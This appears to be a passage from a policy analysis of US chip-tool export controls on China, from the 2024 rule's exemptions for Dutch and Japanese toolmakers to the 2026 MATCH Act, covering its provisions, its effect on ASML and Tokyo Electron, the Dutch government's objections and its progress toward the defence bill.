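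Suppose Tokyo Electron sells a tool to a footnote 5 fab in China. The tool contains ordinary chips but less than 25% controlled American content, so it falls below the older de minimis threshold. Whether it needs an American licence depends on the type of tool and where it ships from.

| Type of tool | Shipped from Japan | Shipped from Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced tool restricted for all of China | No American licence | American licence needed |
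| Tool in a further sensitive category, 3B993 | No American licence | American licence needed |
| Other tool on the footnote 5 list | No American licence | No American licence, because the company's headquarters are in Japan |

A company headquartered in a non-exempt country would need an American licence to ship all three from Malaysia. For Tokyo Electron, the rule mostly closes the route that Japanese chemical companies used in 2019, when they avoided Japan's controls by producing outside Japan. Shipments from Japan still depend on Japanese law, so the Chinese fab gets the tool if Tokyo has not listed it or grants a licence. Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial.

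The rule also did little to restrict servicing by allied companies. It covers goods, including many specially designed parts, but not the work of Dutch or Japanese engineers, and its exemptions apply to parts shipped from the Netherlands and Japan. A ban on servicing was still a proposal in April 2026, when members of Congress included one in the MATCH Act, according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*.

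### Goodrich on enforcement

On the day the rule came out, Goodrich recorded an interview with Elizabeth Economy for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. He did not discuss servicing or the foreign direct product rule there. His main criticism was that Washington wrote long rules and then failed to enforce them. "Your rules are only as good as the ones you enforce," he said, and he thought enforcement had been lacking under the last couple of administrations.

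Economy asked Goodrich what he wished the Biden administration had done differently on China, and he again named implementation. If the government was going to spend political capital with allies and industry, and months drafting a rule, it had to be "committed to actually implementing it". In 2022, speaking for the industry association, he had objected that the United States was acting without its allies. By 2024 the allies had partly joined, and he was asking whether Washington would implement the controls.

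He said the controls would take time to work because of stockpiling and chip smuggling, and that China had also been getting access to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. Chips are far easier to hide than lithography machines. He was sympathetic about the difficulty, since the supply chains cross many jurisdictions and the rules take teams of lawyers to understand.

Goodrich would not say whether the controls had succeeded, because the first big package was only two years old and designing a new chip takes two or three years. He was sure, though, that China would replace foreign technology as fast as it could wherever Washington tried to restrict it. Even narrow controls give Beijing a reason to build up its own industry, so the United States has to decide whether to use its leverage now or later. But China was already investing in all these areas, he said, and it was hard to tell whether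 the controls or the wider breakdown in relations had made it invest more.

Other evidence from that week supports his point about enforcement. In a discussion published in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that the Chinese memory maker CXMT got round the 2022 rule's 18-nanometre limit for DRAM by relabelling its 17-nanometre process as 18.5. BIS now measures memory cell area and chip density instead, which a company cannot change by renaming a process. BIS also warned suppliers about fabs that claim to make older chips but are physically connected to an advanced fab next door.

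In the same discussion, Allen saw the longer Entity List as an admission that the end-use control had not worked well enough. Selling American tools to advanced fabs without a licence was already illegal, he argued, so BIS should not have needed to name the fabs. He added that the Dutch and Japanese were less able to enforce end-use controls, and that a list of names would help them. Peter Harrell, a former White House official, had made a related recommendation in May. In *Testimony of Peter E. Harrell* (2024), he asked for better-resourced export-control offices and a long effort to improve company compliance, like the Treasury's on sanctions after 2001.

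### Whether Washington could have compelled its allies

Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter, thought the administration had made the problem harder than it was, because it did not legally need Dutch or Japanese consent. He argued that it could have applied the foreign direct product rule to any company using American technology and threatened violators with billions of dollars in fines. He also argued that chipmaking tools are too complex for companies to easily remove the American technology. He thought the administration held back because it valued cooperation with allies, and that the long negotiations produced a 200-page rule full of loopholes.

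Schneider is probably right about the law, at least for ASML. Klever herself told parliament that the company has sites in the United States and must follow American rules. He is also right that negotiation caused delays. Allen, who thought the controls had to be multilateral, said the government could update its rules only once a year because it consulted agencies, industry and allies, while Chinese buyers looked for loopholes continuously.

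But the July threat showed some of the drawbacks, and Washington backed down before finding out whether Japan would really refuse. Harrell supported acting before allies when there was a plausible plan to bring them along, but he warned that acting alone too often would give foreign companies a reason to design American components out of their products, which would weaken the rule that Schneider wanted to rely on. Such a redesign might take many years for a machine as complicated as a scanner, and less time for simpler tools.

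Goodrich did not say in the interview whether Washington should compel its allies. He and Schneider both wanted tougher enforcement, but Schneider called effective controls "relatively straightforward" and Goodrich said they were "not easy stuff". On servicing, Goodrich's caution seems better founded. Without the exemptions, American law could have cut off many of the parts that ASML sends to China. But it would not have covered a Dutch engineer working there with parts already in stock, so Washington needed the Dutch government to restrict that work.

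## Chinese sales and the attempt to compel alignment, 2025 to 2026

In 2026 Congress took up the MATCH Act, which would give the Netherlands and Japan a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking tools and their servicing. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own law to their companies. By early December the Dutch government was lobbying against the act, and congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Dutch and Japanese companies also had a lot of money at stake.

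### What the Chinese market is worth

China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking tools in 2024, according to a House committee report summarised in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. That equalled 39% of the main suppliers' worldwide revenue. China's share of revenue at the major Western toolmakers had reached 45% in early 2024, while Chinese fabs were stockpiling. ASML now expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, according to Zhang's (2026) article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*.

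China's share of a company's sales can fall even if sales there don't. If a company makes €40 million of its €100 million in sales in China, and its total sales double while those in China stay flat, China's share drops from 40% to 20%. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that Chinese demand remained strong and that new fabs should support it in 2027 and beyond.

Demand for AI chips elsewhere makes the Chinese market easier to give up. A company with 40% of its sales in China would need to increase its other sales by two-thirds to replace them, but a company with 20% of its sales there would need an increase of only a quarter. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told Global Times that ASML's strong third quarter came mainly from the expansion of advanced chipmaking for AI. But this demand is for high-end lithography machines, so it may not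 help a supplier that depends on older ones.

Estimates of ASML's potential losses vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. According to Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026), JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. If China would otherwise still provide about 20% of sales that year, the cut equals half of ASML's Chinese sales, so the bank seems to expect ASML to keep some of its sales there or find other buyers.

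ASML is the Netherlands' largest company, and the country would bear most of the cost of a ban on its machines, while all of China's military rivals would share the security benefit. The Dutch government therefore has reason to ask for proof that the ban will work and that other countries are giving up something comparable.

### From warnings to a bill

The Netherlands extended its controls again in April 2025, to more measuring and inspection equipment. BIS warned about backfilling that June. But the United States had not substantively updated its own controls on chips or chipmaking tools since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, and the Trump administration had considered loosening some of them. This weakened the US case for asking allies to do more.

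Chris McGuire, a former White House official, made a tougher proposal to Congress in November 2025. He suggested suspending the exemptions that the Netherlands and Japan received in 2024 until their controls matched the American ones. Under the MATCH Act, the United States would negotiate first and apply American law only if the talks failed.

Republican Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced a Senate version the same day. They aimed to stop China from buying "chokepoint" tools that it cannot build itself, according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026).

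The original text of the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) covers any tool that China does not produce in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's, and it names some tools outright, including every immersion DUV machine. Van Gerven (2026) notes in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* that ASML already needs a licence for its more advanced immersion machines. The bill would extend the restriction to its other immersion machines and replace case-by-case decisions with a policy of denial. It would exempt existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and operate.

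The original bill sets out this timetable, counted from the day it becomes law:

| Deadline | What US agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Day 60 | Give Congress a list of the tools and Chinese sites covered |
| Day 90 | Brief Congress on the talks and name the allies that have not yet acted |
| Day 150 | Certify that all allied suppliers have matching controls, or list those that do not |
| Day 240 | Same decision, if the agencies have used a single 90-day extension |

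If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the main deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the extension. To get the extension, the agencies would have to certify that an ally was taking concrete steps towards matching controls, and report what they had done to prevent stockpiling. The original text requires no such report during the first 150 days, although Chinese fabs used a similar period to stock up in 2023. In April, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, warned the secretary of state that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as soon as that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

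### What happens if an ally misses the deadline

The original bill gives Washington two ways to stop a tool shipped from a country that has not acted. Washington could claim control over the tool itself, using a zero threshold for American content and the same presumption about chips as the December 2024 rule. It could also restrict what foreign toolmakers do with American components. For example, BIS might let ASML buy an essential American part only if the finished machine did not go to China.

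The bill also covers servicing, including remote work and advice on adjusting a process, which the 2024 rule largely did not cover. ASML would need an American licence for the work itself, even if its engineers were Dutch and had the parts in stock. According to ChinaTalk, if ASML or Tokyo Electron ignored the requirement, the US government could in theory fine the company, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology.

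That last penalty would be hard to use against ASML. Every maker of the most advanced chips needs ASML's EUV machines, so cutting the company off from American parts would also hurt chipmakers in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Fines are a more believable threat. An ally could avoid the American controls and penalties by controlling the tools and servicing itself, because the original bill lets Washington lift its controls on a country that adopts matching ones and requires it to reimpose them if that country later weakens its own.

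### The narrower version

The original bill alarmed companies in the United States and abroad. It covered advanced Chinese fabs and any site that SMIC, Huawei, several other Chinese chipmakers or any Chinese toolmaker had ever owned or controlled. It also covered the sites of companies that had joint ventures or research agreements with those firms. Baumgartner offered a narrower substitute two weeks later, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026).

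| | Original bill | April substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | Barred throughout China | Still barred throughout China |
| Cryogenic etching tools, which carve at very low temperatures | Barred throughout China | Countrywide ban removed |
| Sales to named chipmakers | Barred for any site connected with a long list of companies | Barred for SMIC, CXMT and YMTC sites that cannot use American tools |
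| Servicing at covered sites | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed, without a policy of denial |

The changes help Japan more than the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron and its American rival Lam Research both make cryogenic etching tools, while the countrywide ban on immersion machines mainly affects ASML. Japan already requires licences for all immersion machines, so on lithography it would mainly have to refuse applications it now judges case by case. Tokyo Electron would still lose sales to the three chipmakers' restricted sites and need permission to service tools there.

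The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the amended bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8 (US House of Representatives, 2026). ChinaTalk found the House and Senate versions identical in substance, though the Senate's puts more weight on "positive incentives" for allies.

### Whether it would slow Chinese chipmaking

Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, argued for the bill in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips," he said, and he thought it probably would not be able to for years. This is too strong, since Chinese fabs already own many of the machines and China makes some tools itself. The bill's effect on those fabs' current output would depend mostly on its servicing rules.

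ChinaTalk gives good reasons to doubt some experts' prediction that the machines would stop working within a year without foreign servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their service engineers in China, often through subcontractors. If the companies left, Chinese fabs could hire the same people, probably at higher pay. The specialists ASML sends from the Netherlands would be harder to replace.

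Parts are a bigger problem for China. The laser light source in a DUV machine wears out, and the replacement usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton, a Japanese company. According to ChinaTalk, the bill is unclear on whether those suppliers could still deliver a laser to a fab that ASML could no longer service. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might provide a substitute, and unauthorised suppliers sell copies of other parts.

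The effect would differ by type of tool. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level needed for advanced chips, though they may process fewer wafers per hour and Chinese companies could not quickly make enough of them. China has no comparable replacement for ASML's lithography machines. The case for restricting servicing is therefore strongest for immersion DUV machines, which a fab would have the most trouble replacing.

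According to Zhang, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so. Goodrich noted in 2024 that China was already investing in all these areas, so it is hard to know how much a new ban would add to that effort.

Supporters also argue that the bill would put American toolmakers back on equal terms with allied rivals that can still service advanced Chinese fabs. ChinaTalk says servicing brings in as much as 25% of a company's income. That figure cannot be right for ASML in 2026, since all its Chinese sales, including new machines, make up only about 20% of its revenue. The complaint about unequal treatment is still reasonable even if the sums are smaller.

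It is also close to Goodrich's 2022 objection. Either a negotiated agreement or a successful threat would resolve that objection. But the bill could give ASML and Tokyo Electron a reason to move away from American technology, the other danger he warned of that year. His 2022 remarks do not show whether he supports the MATCH Act.

### The Dutch case against the bill

The Dutch government objects first to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may export. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said in December that "the Netherlands decides its own export control policy" and its own national security policy, according to Darroch. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November the government called the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales unacceptable between partners. The government also cited the economic risk to ASML, according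 to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

The prime minister, Rob Jetten, also objects to the bill's scale. According to Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, he called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said it would damage American interests too. This objection was stronger against the original bill, which would have banned all servicing at a very wide range of sites. It still has some force against the substitute, whose ban on immersion machines covers Chinese fabs that make only older kinds of chip. Supporters can reply that the Dutch government itself accepted in 2024 that older machines could help make advanced chips.

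The Dutch have tried to show that they are reliable without accepting the bill. In June 2026 they joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains, which Japan had also joined. The Dutch government hoped this would persuade Congress that more restrictions on ASML were unnecessary, Darroch writes. Joining does not by itself stop machines or engineers from going to China, so it was unlikely to satisfy members of Congress who wanted to stop them.

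ChinaTalk compares the bill with Ronald Reagan's 1982 attempt to stop a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. With little consultation, Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to halt work. European governments told the companies to continue, and he withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk argues that the allies would react less strongly this time, because negotiations have gone on for years and the bill threatens particular companies more than any country's security. Negotiations have indeed gone on for years, but the second reason is less convincing, since Sjoerdsma treats the right to decide as a national security matter in itself.

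### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

Sponsors want their bills included in the defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July the Senate's version was set to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). But the defence bill was in trouble. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version, mainly over the war in Iran, and the following week the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026).

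On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval needed to attach all three bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The MATCH Act was therefore close to passing, but Congress could still drop it, as it did with an earlier chip bill that Nvidia and the White House opposed in 2025.

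Reports from that week differ on servicing. Darroch writes that the bill would bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold in China, while Faisal reports that negotiators had softened this to a requirement for American permission. Faisal's account fits the April substitute and is probably more accurate. The difference matters a great deal to ASML, but a licence requirement would still let Washington refuse every application.

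Jetten planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, the ANP news agency reported in Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami* (2026). He then announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington. "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect," he said. Congress was due to vote later that month.
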